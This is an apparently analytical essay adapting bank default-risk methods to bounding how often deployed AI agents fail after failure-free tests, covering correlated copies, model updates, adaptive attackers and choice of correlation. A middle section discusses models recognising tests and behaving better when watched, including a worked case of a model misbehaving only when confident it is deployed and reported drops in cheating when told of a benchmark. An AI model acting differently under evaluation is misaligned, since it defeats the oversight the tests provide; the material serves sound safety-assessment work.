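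A very large number of trials can't fully make up for a small number of draws of the common factor. The Moody's data contain 53,630 borrower-years but cover only 21 years. With the same two correlations, Tasche's 95% bound from these data is 0.36%, compared with about 0.13% if the defaults were independent.

An AI developer with a fixed number of trials would therefore do better to spread them over several periods or settings than to run them all at once. Each new period should use new scenarios, since repeats count for less. The common factor must also change between periods. If the factor is the condition of the websites and tools that the copies use, testing again a month later may provide a new draw. If it is a flaw in the weights, every test of that model has the same draw, and it is questionable whether the developer should be bounding an average over other draws.

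## Deciding whether the test conditions carry over to deployment

With 300 clean trials, the 95% bound is 0.99% without a common factor and 2.78% with one at ρ = 0.12. Both can be correct for the same model, because 0.99% bounds the conditional failure rate during the test and 2.78% bounds the average failure rate over all conditions. To decide which bound applies in deployment, the developer has to work out what the common factor is and whether it will change.

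### When nothing changes

Suppose the common factor is luck in training. Training involves random choices, so if a developer trained the same design 100 times, some of the resulting models might be more prone to deleting data than others. The failure rate p is then an average over all the models that training could produce. But the developer releases only one of them, so users need a bound on that model's failure rate.

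Once training is over, the common factor has a fixed value and the model has a fixed conditional failure rate G. If the developer draws test inputs at random, and independently of one another, from the situations that users will bring, the trials are independent and the simple formula gives a 95% bound on G of about 3/n. Correlation between copies doesn't weaken this bound, because the copies have the same weights and a test of one is a test of all. A bank can't make this argument about its loans, because it observes defaults in one year's economy and lends in the next year's.

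The argument applies only to conditions that are the same in testing and deployment. The weights will be the same, but if all the trials ran in one week, the websites and tools that the copies use may be different in deployment. The standing instructions and the settings that control randomness must also stay the same.

### When conditions change after the test

The common factor can take a new value after an update, a new tool, rewritten instructions, or a news event that changes what people ask. The conditional rate during the test is then the wrong rate to bound. If the new value is an independent draw from the same distribution, the expected failure rate is p, so the bound of 2.78% applies.

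Even that is only an average, so the actual draw may be worse. The table assumes that p equals its bound of 2.78% and ρ is 0.12.

| Draw of the common factor | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.1% |
| Worse than 95% of draws | 7.6% |
| Worse than 99% of draws | 11.9% |
| Worse than 99.9% of draws | 18.4% |

A developer who wants a limit for the next version rather than the average version should use the 7.6%. It is guaranteed to hold with only 90% confidence, because the bound on p may be too low or the new draw may be among the worst 5%. The risk also grows with the number of changes. Over ten independent draws, the chance that at least one is among the worst 5% is 40%.

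Few real changes make a model's new failure rate completely independent of its old one. After a small update, a failure-free test of the old version is still some evidence about the new one, and how much depends on how confident the developer can be that the update made nothing worse.

### Updates during testing

Makers of self-driving cars have this problem, because they keep changing the software while the test miles accumulate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, calculated how many more miles a new version needs after an older one has driven without a fatal accident. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend and then use the least favourable prior consistent with them.

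In the main example, the target is the fatality rate of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessors are 90% confident that the first version of the car is at least 100 times safer than that. Given this prior confidence, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough for 95% confidence that the car meets the target. The classical formula would require 275 million.

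The company then updates the software. If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessors think it is probably at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessors had a strong belief about how safe the old version was, but have only the weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

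The same calculation works for AI models. Let θ be the confidence that the old version met a strict goal ε, and φ the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. The old version has completed a trials without a failure and the new one b. The least favourable prior contains just three possibilities:

- Both versions fail at rate ε (probability θ + φ − 1).
- Both fail at the limit p that the developer wants to rule out (probability 1 − θ).
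- The old version almost never fails, but the new one fails at rate p (probability 1 − φ).

Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities by (1 − ε)^(a + b), (1 − p)^(a + b) and (1 − p)^b respectively. The confidence in the new version is the first product divided by the sum of all three. Only trials of the new version can reduce the third product.

Suppose the limit is 1%, the goal is 0.01%, the developer is 90% confident that the old version met the goal, and the old version has passed 300 independent trials. The new version then needs this many clean trials for 95% confidence:

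| Confidence that the update made nothing worse | Clean trials of the new version |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0 |
| 90% | 95 |
| 80% | 176 |
| 50% | 323 |

Starting again with the classical formula would take 299 trials, so at 50% the old record doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The reductions in the other rows also depend on the 90% belief in the strict goal, which few developers could defend for a rare failure that nobody has studied.

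More clean trials of the old version can count against the new one. With 10,000 clean trials of the old version and 80% confidence in the update, the requirement rises from 176 to 271. A model that just met the goal of one failure in 10,000 would need some luck to pass that many trials, so the clean record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one isn't.

A developer whose versions have each failed less often than the last can't assume from that trend that every update is an improvement. A forecast based on past versions will miss a bad update until the next failure. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) fitted such trends to 51 months of data from the self-driving company Waymo on how often human drivers took over. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but in the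 later paper they argue against using them to decide whether a car is safe.

Zhao and colleagues give one reason why miles driven before a software update might still count. A car may have a simple safety system, separate from the part that learns, that stops it in an emergency. If this system prevents most accidents and doesn't change, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. An AI agent could have a similar safeguard, such as a permission system that blocks deletions. Even then, the failure rate could change, because an update can change which mistakes the safeguard has to catch.

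### Flaws that never show in tests

Some flaws may have no chance of appearing in a test, either because the test lacks the trigger or because the model detects the test and behaves differently. Trials without failures are then no evidence that the model lacks those flaws.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a certain flaw, and that without it the model never fails. If the flaw would cause a failure in 1% of test trials, a model with the flaw has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 of them. The probability of the flaw after a clean test is:

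0.05 × 0.049 / (0.05 × 0.049 + 0.95) = 0.26%

If the flaw never shows in tests, a model that has it is certain to pass. The chance of passing despite the flaw is then 1 instead of 0.049, and the probability that the model has the flaw stays at 5%, even after a million clean trials.

The developer usually won't know whether the flaw would show up in tests. If there is an even chance that it would, 300 clean trials reduce the probability of the flaw from 5% to 2.7%, and more trials can't reduce it below about 2.6%. This remaining risk can easily exceed the statistical risk. With no failures in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% bound on the failure rate is 0.10%. A 5% chance of a hidden flaw that causes failures in 2% of real uses also adds 0.10% to the expected failure rate.

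The probability that the flaw is still there after a clean test depends on how likely it was before the test and how likely it was to stay hidden during it. The clean test can't provide either figure. Research on whether models can tell tests from real use has some bearing on the second.

### Whether models can tell tests from real use

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. After each one, they asked the model up to five questions about whether the transcript came from a test, and averaged the answers into a score. They report AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google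 families, the newest model had the highest AUROC.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted, since a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice by itself. That assumes the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources, which may differ from any company's actual traffic. The models also often mistook real use for tests. Six of them did so in about half of their answers about real coding sessions.

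A model that recognizes tests imperfectly could still hide a flaw by misbehaving only when it is most confident that the situation is real. Suppose it scores how much each situation looks like a test, its scores for tests and for real uses follow normal distributions of equal width, and it misbehaves only below a score that one test in 1,000 would fall under. It would have a 74% chance of passing 300 trials. It would misbehave in about 9% of real uses if its AUROC for telling tests from real uses were 0.89, and in about 2% if it were 0.76. Nobody has shown that a model does this, but a developer can't rule it out by pointing out that models recognize tests unreliably.

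Developers often check whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model does so in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. This comparison is a useful check on whether the tests look contrived, but the report acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

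Experiments on open models suggest that models often don't say so when they recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal in the internal activity of each of six models that separates test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. They also gave each model 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and collected three answers to each. In at least 93.9% of every model's answers, a grader found no sign that the model thought it was being tested. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain such a sign. The test prompts also differed from the real ones in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

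### Whether it changes what they do

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for the bound only if recognition changes its failure rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, treats whether a model detects a test and whether it changes its behaviour as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they don't specify which of the two was measured.

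Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tasks were long, and the models had to respond properly to warnings, restrictions or obstacles along the way. All six did worse in the tests. If the same is true of the failure a developer is testing for, a bound from the test will be too high for real use, which is safer than a bound that is too low.

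Hsu and Arnesen also told the models that they were in a test, which made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

A small experiment on a newer model points towards the more dangerous error, in which tests understate the failure rate in deployment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task. The drop may also be consistent with the OpenAI results, because the added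 line both identifies the task as a test and gives a clue to the test's purpose.

In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing the model's tendency to say it was being tested in some cases made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

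For the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during audits. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found activity linking the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's report gives little idea of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

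Other research has found small effects. When Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open models, the answers changed slightly at most (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). Models may also suspect they are being tested when they are not, which would make the two settings more alike. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were in a test even when their instructions described a real deployment.

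If a developer could measure the ratio of real to test failure rates, it could multiply the bound by that ratio. With the ratio from peralice's task, 34 to 7, the 0.99% bound would become 4.8%. But these experiments measured behaviour common enough to count in both settings. A failure that has never occurred in a test has no measured ratio, and another behaviour's ratio may be a poor substitute. The evidence makes a hidden flaw plausible enough that the developer should give it some probability, but it doesn't show what that probability should be.

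### What carries over from bank risk models

Banks don't have to worry that borrowers will repay only while someone is checking the model. This is one of several differences that Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, discuss in their analysis of which banking methods suit AI agents. They start from the formula for a bank's expected loss, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that the bank can't recover and by the amount owed. Their version for AI agents is:

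expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity depends on how much of the damage the operator can detect and undo, and reach depends on how many records, accounts or systems the agent can affect. The table summarises judgements of what carries over from testing to deployment.

| In banking | For AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | Partly, because incidents are few and their rate changes |
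| Share of the loan lost | Severity after detection and repair | Partly |
| Common factor in the Vasicek model | An attack that affects many agents | Yes |
| Spreading risk over many loans | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| Capital held against losses | Limits on what agents can do | No |

So the part of the method that produces correlated failures still applies, but the probabilities that go into it are less reliable. The formula can also underestimate losses if its three factors are averaged separately, because an attack can raise all three at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 12-step sessions, 3% of which were attacked. An attack raised the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% per step, so at least one occurred in 91% of attacked sessions, compared with 5% of the others. Attacks also made the damage harder to undo and more widespread. The average loss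 per session was $1,775, but multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Of the costliest 1% of sessions, 98% had been attacked.

Nagaraj and Lee stress that those figures are illustrative, but the figures show why a developer shouldn't simply multiply a bound on the failure rate by the average damage per failure, and how much a test could miss by leaving out attacks.

AI developers have no equivalent to a bank's capital, which is another reason for them to avoid the moderate confidence levels that suit banks. A bank that underestimates a default rate can cover some of the loss from its reserves, but an AI developer cannot use reserves to restore a deleted database that had no backup or make leaked records private again.

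### Attackers who adapt

Nagaraj and Lee's most serious objection is that the common factor in AI failures differs in kind from the one in banking. In banking it is the state of the economy, which doesn't react to a bank's defences. Past default rates are informative about future ones as long as the economy stays in the same general regime. For AI agents, they argue, the main cause of extreme losses is an attacker, who looks for whatever the defences miss. The attacks a developer has already seen put no limit on those still to come. They therefore think nobody can assign reliable probabilities to future attacks.

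In the Vasicek model, the objection means that the attacker chooses the common factor instead of it being drawn at random. Suppose p is 2.78%, ρ is 0.12, and an attacker can try 100 independent variations and keep the one that works best. The conditional failure rate would then typically be about 13%, or about 26% with 10,000 variations. An attacker who could set the factor to any value could push the rate as close to 100% as they liked, so the bound on p would not limit it.

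Nagaraj and Lee propose choosing safeguards that hold up against the worst attack in a defined set, which contains every attack below a certain cost to the attacker. This method doesn't require estimating how likely each attack is. But someone still has to estimate the costs and decide which attacks belong in the set, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that they haven't solved how to calibrate their framework with real data. Their method can't replace the upper bound as a summary of a test with no failures, because it is a way to choose safeguards and doesn't bound the failure rate.

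The contrast with banking is also less sharp than it looks, because a record without defaults can mislead even when nobody is attacking the borrowers. Two years without a default among Moody's investment-grade borrowers were a poor guide to 2008. Banks still use the method, with a correlation and a margin of caution to allow for bad years. An AI developer can do the same for changes that are not aimed at the model's weak points, such as a redesigned website or a change in what users ask.

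The objection is decisive for failures that someone is trying to cause. A test with no failures against known attacks bounds the failure rate for those attacks, at the frequency the test included them, and new attacks can succeed far more often. The objection is much weaker for accidents, such as a model deleting data because it misunderstood an ordinary request. If the weights and the circumstances stay the same, the 3/n bound for accidents doesn't rely on past frequencies from other models or periods.

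A developer should therefore make separate claims about accidents and attacks, and state the conditions under which each holds. Nagaraj and Lee recommend validating an agent again whenever its underlying model changes, and assuming that changes to its instructions or tools can make earlier estimates just as unreliable. They also recommend revising the set of attacks when a new type appears. For the database assistant, a new type of attack would invalidate the claim about malicious deletions but not the bound on accidental ones. An update to the model would call both into question.

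## Choosing a correlation, or doing without one

When conditions may change after the test, the bound on the average failure rate depends heavily on the latent correlation ρ. For 300 trials with no failures under one draw of the common factor, the 95% bound is 2.78% if ρ is 0.12, about 6% if it is 0.24, and about 15% if it is 0.42. A developer therefore needs either a good reason for the value of ρ it chooses or a method that doesn't require a value.

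### Why a clean test can't supply the value

The developer can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because a failure rate of zero fits that result perfectly whatever the value of ρ. The same is true of the within-scenario correlation r.

Tasche notes that the maximum likelihood estimate of ρ, the standard statistical estimate, can be above zero only if there was at least one default. Even one default may not be enough, since the estimate is zero in his invented example of 1,000 borrower-years with a single default. A developer who estimated ρ this way would therefore be using the formula for independent trials, which gives the lowest bound.

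Banks usually take the correlation ρ from the Basel II rules, which set a range of 0.12 to 0.24 for corporate loans. Tasche used 0.18 and 0.24 in his examples but saw "no convincing rationale" for preferring them to other values. Tasche (2003) suggested in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* that national supervisors choose the value, and thought 0.05 appropriate for Germany.

That lower figure was for a different task, checking whether a bank had too many defaults to be consistent with its forecast. A high ρ makes that check more lenient, because a bad year can then account for more of the defaults. After a clean test, though, a high ρ makes the bound more cautious. So even a well-supported value from banking may err in the wrong direction when used for another purpose. The Basel range also describes companies that share an economy, so it can't justify a value for copies that share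 weights, instructions and tools.

### Estimating ρ from a milder failure

A developer can instead study a milder failure that does occur, such as changing a record without asking, and measure how strongly it clusters. A setting is one draw of the common factor, for example one day or one version of the tools. The developer runs two copies in each of many settings, giving each copy a different scenario. If both copies ran the same scenario, they might fail together only because it was hard.

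Suppose each copy fails in 5% of settings and both fail in 1%. If the copies were independent, both would fail in only 0.25%. The failure correlation is:

(0.01 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.16

The latent correlation is the value of ρ at which the Vasicek model gives the same joint failure rate. Tasche's formula for that rate is:

P(both fail) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p), Φ⁻¹(p); ρ)

Φ₂(t, t; ρ) is the probability that two standard normal draws with correlation ρ are both at or below t. For p = 5%, t is −1.645, and the joint rate reaches 1% when ρ is about 0.42.

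Statistical software can calculate Φ₂, but Excel has no function for it. Tasche's 2003 paper gives an approximation that needs only a quadratic equation:

P(both fail) ≈ p² + e^(−t²)/(2π) × (ρ + ρ²t²/2)

Here it gives 0.44 instead of 0.42. Tasche warns that it becomes less accurate when ρ is 0.2 or more.

The estimate needs a lot of data. With 1,000 settings, the developer would expect about ten in which both copies fail. If it sees exactly ten, the 95% interval for the joint rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the 5% rate were known exactly, ρ could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.67. Running more copies in each setting helps, but no number of copies can make up for too few settings.

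### Why the two correlations must not be confused

A developer who entered the failure correlation of 0.16 into the Vasicek formula as ρ would get a bound of about 3.7% for 300 clean trials. The correct value, 0.42, gives a bound of about 15%. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are called correlations and both lie between 0 and 1 here.

The failure correlation also changes with the failure rate, even if ρ stays the same. These are the values for ρ = 0.42:

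| Average failure rate | Failure correlation | Chance that a second copy fails if the first does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 9.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 3.3% |

A failure correlation of 0.03 looks negligible, but in the last row one copy's failure makes another's 33 times as likely as usual.

The difference can be even larger for loans. In the Moody's data on investment-grade borrowers, the yearly default counts imply a failure correlation of only about 0.002 but a latent correlation of roughly 0.1. The data cover 53,630 borrower-years, but these estimates rest mainly on three years, because 237 of the 251 pairs of defaults that fell in the same year came from 2002, 2008 and 2009.

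### When a milder failure can stand in for a grave one

Using the milder failure's ρ for the serious one assumes that the same common factor drives both failures and accounts for the same share of the variance in each. In the Vasicek model, both assumptions would hold if a single score with two thresholds determined both failures. For example, the database assistant might change a record without asking when its score fell below −1.645, and delete data when it fell below −3.09, which would happen once in 1,000 trials.

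This is plausible if both failures come from misreading what the user wants, but not if unrequested changes come from chance variation in the model's wording and deletions happen only when a tool returns a garbled reply. Unrequested changes would then show little clustering, but every copy using the tool might delete data on the same day. The estimate of ρ from the milder failure would be too low for deletions.

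The developer can partly check the assumption by estimating ρ separately for failures of two or three degrees of severity and comparing the estimates. Earlier models that sometimes committed the grave failure provide better evidence, if their copies ran under enough different settings. Neither check can rule out a trigger that has never appeared.

We should carry over ρ rather than the failure correlation. Keeping the failure correlation at 0.16 for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials would require a ρ of about 0.70. In the Vasicek model, ρ is the stable quantity, but that is also an assumption, and an old experiment on software gives a reason to doubt it.

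### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a common idea in software engineering, that a computer can rely on a majority vote among separately written versions of a program because their errors should rarely coincide. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program without communicating. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and found that the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

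In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used five such systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and kept the 48 programs that passed all 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, 21 of the 48 programs failed at least once. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

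The failures were rare but often identical. Of the 210 pairs among the 21 failing programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, which is a failure correlation of 1. In each language, 419 inputs, or about 0.04%, each caused two or more programs to fail. At that rate, the Vasicek model with ρ = 0.42 would give a failure correlation of only about 0.02. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them.

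So rare failures can be as correlated as common ones, or more so, even though the Vasicek model with a fixed ρ makes them less correlated. If they share one specific cause, they can be perfectly correlated. A developer who takes ρ from a milder failure should treat it as a plausible value, not an upper limit.

### Measured correlations between AI models

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. For each model, they averaged the trades from five runs per scenario and removed the part that a straight-line response to the gap could explain. They then measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

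If N models have remainders with variance σ² and average correlation ρ̄, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ̄)σ²/N + ρ̄σ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. The variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged. The ratio of these two values implies a ρ̄ of about 0.48.

This is more like a latent correlation than a failure correlation, because it describes a continuous quantity. But it is not a value of ρ for a harmful failure. Averaging five runs also removes some of each model's own noise, so the models look more alike than they would in single runs.

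Ross and colleagues found that more capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. They compared only 21 pairs, and each model appeared in six of them, so the pairs were not independent evidence.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) examined whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. The study covered 703 pairs from 38 models and allowed for the overlap among pairs when calculating uncertainty. To measure differences in writing, the researchers compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, separately and together. Answers with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The researchers repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled to adjust for length and for how often each character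 appeared.

They then counted how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of benchmarks. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on every set, after controlling for ability and for differences in meaning. The average partial rank correlation was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability.

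The effect is modest and doesn't convert into a value of ρ. The method could help a developer choose a second model to check the first, but it can't help with copies of a single model, which have none of the diversity it relies on.

### What this implies for copies of one model

Copies should be at least as correlated as different models that face the same situations. The reasoning starts from a formula that Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, takes from the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee. Let f(x) and g(x) be two models' failure probabilities in situation x. If chance affects each model separately once the situation is fixed, then:

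P(both fail) = average of f × average of g + covariance of f and g

The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail in the same situations. For two copies of one model, f and g are the same function, so the covariance becomes the variance of f. A covariance can't exceed the geometric mean of the two variances, so the failure correlation between two different models can't exceed the geometric mean of the correlations among each model's own copies. For at least one of the models, then, the correlation among its copies is at least as high as the correlation between the two models.

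Direct evidence supports this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among them. Voting among three programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from more than one model, and 27% when all three came from the same model. With five programs, the figures were 44% and 24%. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference.

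This is consistent with the finding that sharing a provider hardly mattered, because Ross and colleagues compared different models from one company, whereas Nogueira and colleagues compared repeated outputs from one model.

In all these comparisons, the models or programs received the same inputs. Copies in deployment mostly receive different requests, and the ρ in the clean-test bound is the correlation between their failures on those different requests. A correlation measured on identical inputs also reflects how difficult those inputs are, so it may be too high to use as ρ. None of the studies gives a value that a developer could simply adopt.

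A market simulation by Ross and colleagues comes closer. Copies of one model traded, each with its own cash and holdings, and all read the same commentary. With neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards the asset's true value. When the commentary falsely claimed that the asset was overvalued, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68%, 54% or 42%, depending on the model. A shared influence can therefore make copies err together, but the researchers designed the false commentary to mislead, so the result is better evidence about attacks than about accidents.

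### Stating a doubt instead of a correlation

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues used for updates to self-driving cars, can remove the need to choose ρ. Salako extended it to tests that may be dependent, but that version required a full prior distribution for the failure rate. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2023) replaced the full prior with a few numbers.

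The assessor chooses a limit b that the failure rate should not exceed and a stricter goal ε. They then state their confidence θ, before testing, that the rate is no higher than ε, and the probability d that the trials are positively correlated. They don't have to say how strong the correlation would be. Salako and Zhao also allow for negative correlation, where a failure makes the next one less likely, but it hardly affects the result of a test with no failures.

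If d is no more than 1 − θ and the assessor rules out negative correlation, the least favourable prior has three possibilities:

- The failure rate is exactly ε and the trials are independent (probability θ).
- The rate is just above b and the trials are independent (probability 1 − θ − d).
- The rate is just above b and the trials all pass or all fail together (probability d).

The chances of n clean trials are (1 − ε)^n, (1 − b)^n and 1 − b respectively. Bayes' rule gives the lowest confidence that the rate is within the limit:

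θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)^n + d(1 − b)]

The last term does not depend on n, so more clean trials can't reduce it. Salako and Zhao derive their result from a model in which each trial depends only on the one before. But under any form of dependence, if the failure rate is b, the probability of a clean test is at most 1 − b, because the first trial alone fails with probability b. No form of dependence can therefore be worse than the third possibility.

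### A worked example

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and the limit is one failure in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The earlier paper uses that figure for someone who is a little sceptical of independence.

| Clean tests | Confidence, no doubt about independence | Confidence, 5% doubt |
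|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

If there is some doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence that the system meets the goal never gets much above 90%, and it starts to fall after about 36,000 clean tests. It falls because a longer clean record is better explained by a worse system whose tests all pass or fail together. Such a system would have a 99.99% chance of passing 300,000 tests, while a system that exactly met the goal would have only a 5% chance if its tests were independent.

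The fall results partly from the least favourable prior, under which a system that meets the goal only just meets it. If the assessor is instead 70% confident that the system has no faults, as in another of the examples, confidence keeps rising. With 5% doubt, it approaches but never exceeds 93%. Salako and Zhao consider this belief reasonable for some simple protection systems in nuclear plants, but not for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning. The same objection applies to language models.

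A few failures can even help, because a mix of failures and passes rules out the possibility that all trials must have the same outcome. Confidence can then approach 100% given enough further trials without failure, but only if the assessor's initial doubts about independence are not too strong. Each failure also greatly increases the number of trials needed.

Even a very small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound. In another example, with 100,000 tests and no failures, the 99% bound is 0.0047% if the assessor is certain of independence. With a doubt of 0.35%, Salako and Zhao give a bound of 10%, and their formula with 70% prior confidence gives about 26%.

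### What each method demands

Suppose the developer of the database assistant has 300 clean trials and a failure-rate limit of 1%. Before the test, it was 90% confident that the failure rate was no higher than 0.01%. If it is certain that the trials are independent, its confidence that the failure rate is within the limit rises to 99.4%. If it has 5% doubt about independence, its confidence rises only to 94.4%, and no number of clean trials would raise it above about 94.5%. The developer could reach 95% confidence only if its doubt were below about 4.5%.

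The developer has avoided choosing ρ but must defend the 90%, which is as hard here as it was when assessing an update. The Vasicek bound requires no prior belief about the failure rate, but it does require a value for ρ and the assumption that one normal factor describes how the trials are related.

The doubt about independence, d, is also hard to keep small. Trials that share tools, instructions and a test week are almost certainly correlated to some degree, so a realistic value of d might be close to 100%. Once d reaches 10% in this example, testing can't raise the developer's confidence above roughly the 90% it started with. Because the assessor has not limited the strength of the correlation, the theorem allows for any correlation to be total, which is too pessimistic for trials known to be mildly correlated.

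The Vasicek model therefore suits a partial dependence that the developer expects and can study, such as one caused by weekly changes in the tools. Conservative Bayesian inference is suited to cases where there is a small chance that the whole test was uninformative, perhaps because the grader was broken or the AI model recognised the test.

For partial dependence, the developer can also find the highest ρ at which its claim holds. If the tolerable failure rate is 5%, 300 clean trials under one draw of the factor are enough at 95% confidence as long as ρ is below about 0.2. The developer then only has to argue that ρ is below that threshold, and a reviewer can check this against the evidence from milder failures. The estimate of 0.42 in the earlier example would count against the claim, while an estimate of 0.05 would support it if it came from enough settings and the milder failure had the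 same causes as the grave one.

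## Estimating how many copies could fail together

A developer with a bound on the average failure rate p and a defensible value of ρ can estimate how many of its deployed copies might fail on the same day. Banks use the same kind of calculation to decide how much capital to hold against a bad year.

### The share that fails on a bad day

Suppose 10,000 copies each do one task a day, and the common factor takes a new value s every day. Given s, each copy fails with probability G(p, ρ, s), independently of the others. With this many copies, the random variation between them nearly averages out, so the share that fails that day is close to G.

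Low values of s are the bad ones. If only a fraction 1 − q of days are worse than a given day, then s on that day is Φ⁻¹(1 − q), which equals −Φ⁻¹(q). Putting this into the formula for G gives the share of copies that fail:

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(q)) / √(1 − ρ))

Basel II's capital formula uses this expression with q = 99.9%. For p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.12, Φ⁻¹(p) is −3.09 and Φ⁻¹(q) is 3.09. The numerator is −3.09 + 0.346 × 3.09, or −2.02. Dividing by 0.938 gives −2.15, and Φ of that is about 1.57%, or 157 copies in 10,000.

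Some papers, such as *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory* (2012), use the factor's weight β in place of √ρ in the formula, so a β of 0.3 is a ρ of only 0.09.

| Failures among 10,000 copies, p = 0.1% | Independent | ρ = 0.12 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Median day | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst day in 20 | 15 | 36 | 32 |
| Worst day in 100 | 18 | 74 | 205 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | 21 | 157 | about 1,000 |
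| Chance of a day with no failures | 0.005% | 12% | 69% |

Correlation leaves the average at ten failures but concentrates them on fewer days, with more failures on each. The worst day in 20 has slightly fewer failures at ρ = 0.5 than at ρ = 0.12, so an operator who planned only for that day would prepare less for the system with ρ = 0.5, even though it is more dangerous.

The worst day in 1,000 happens roughly once every three years. If the common factor changed every hour and each copy did one task an hour, the same number of failures would happen roughly once every six weeks.

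The formula works only for a large number of copies. For 50 copies at ρ = 0.12, it gives 0.8 of a failure in the worst period in 1,000. With so few copies, the operator should average the binomial probabilities over the values of s, as in the calculation of the bound.

### Putting a bound into the formula

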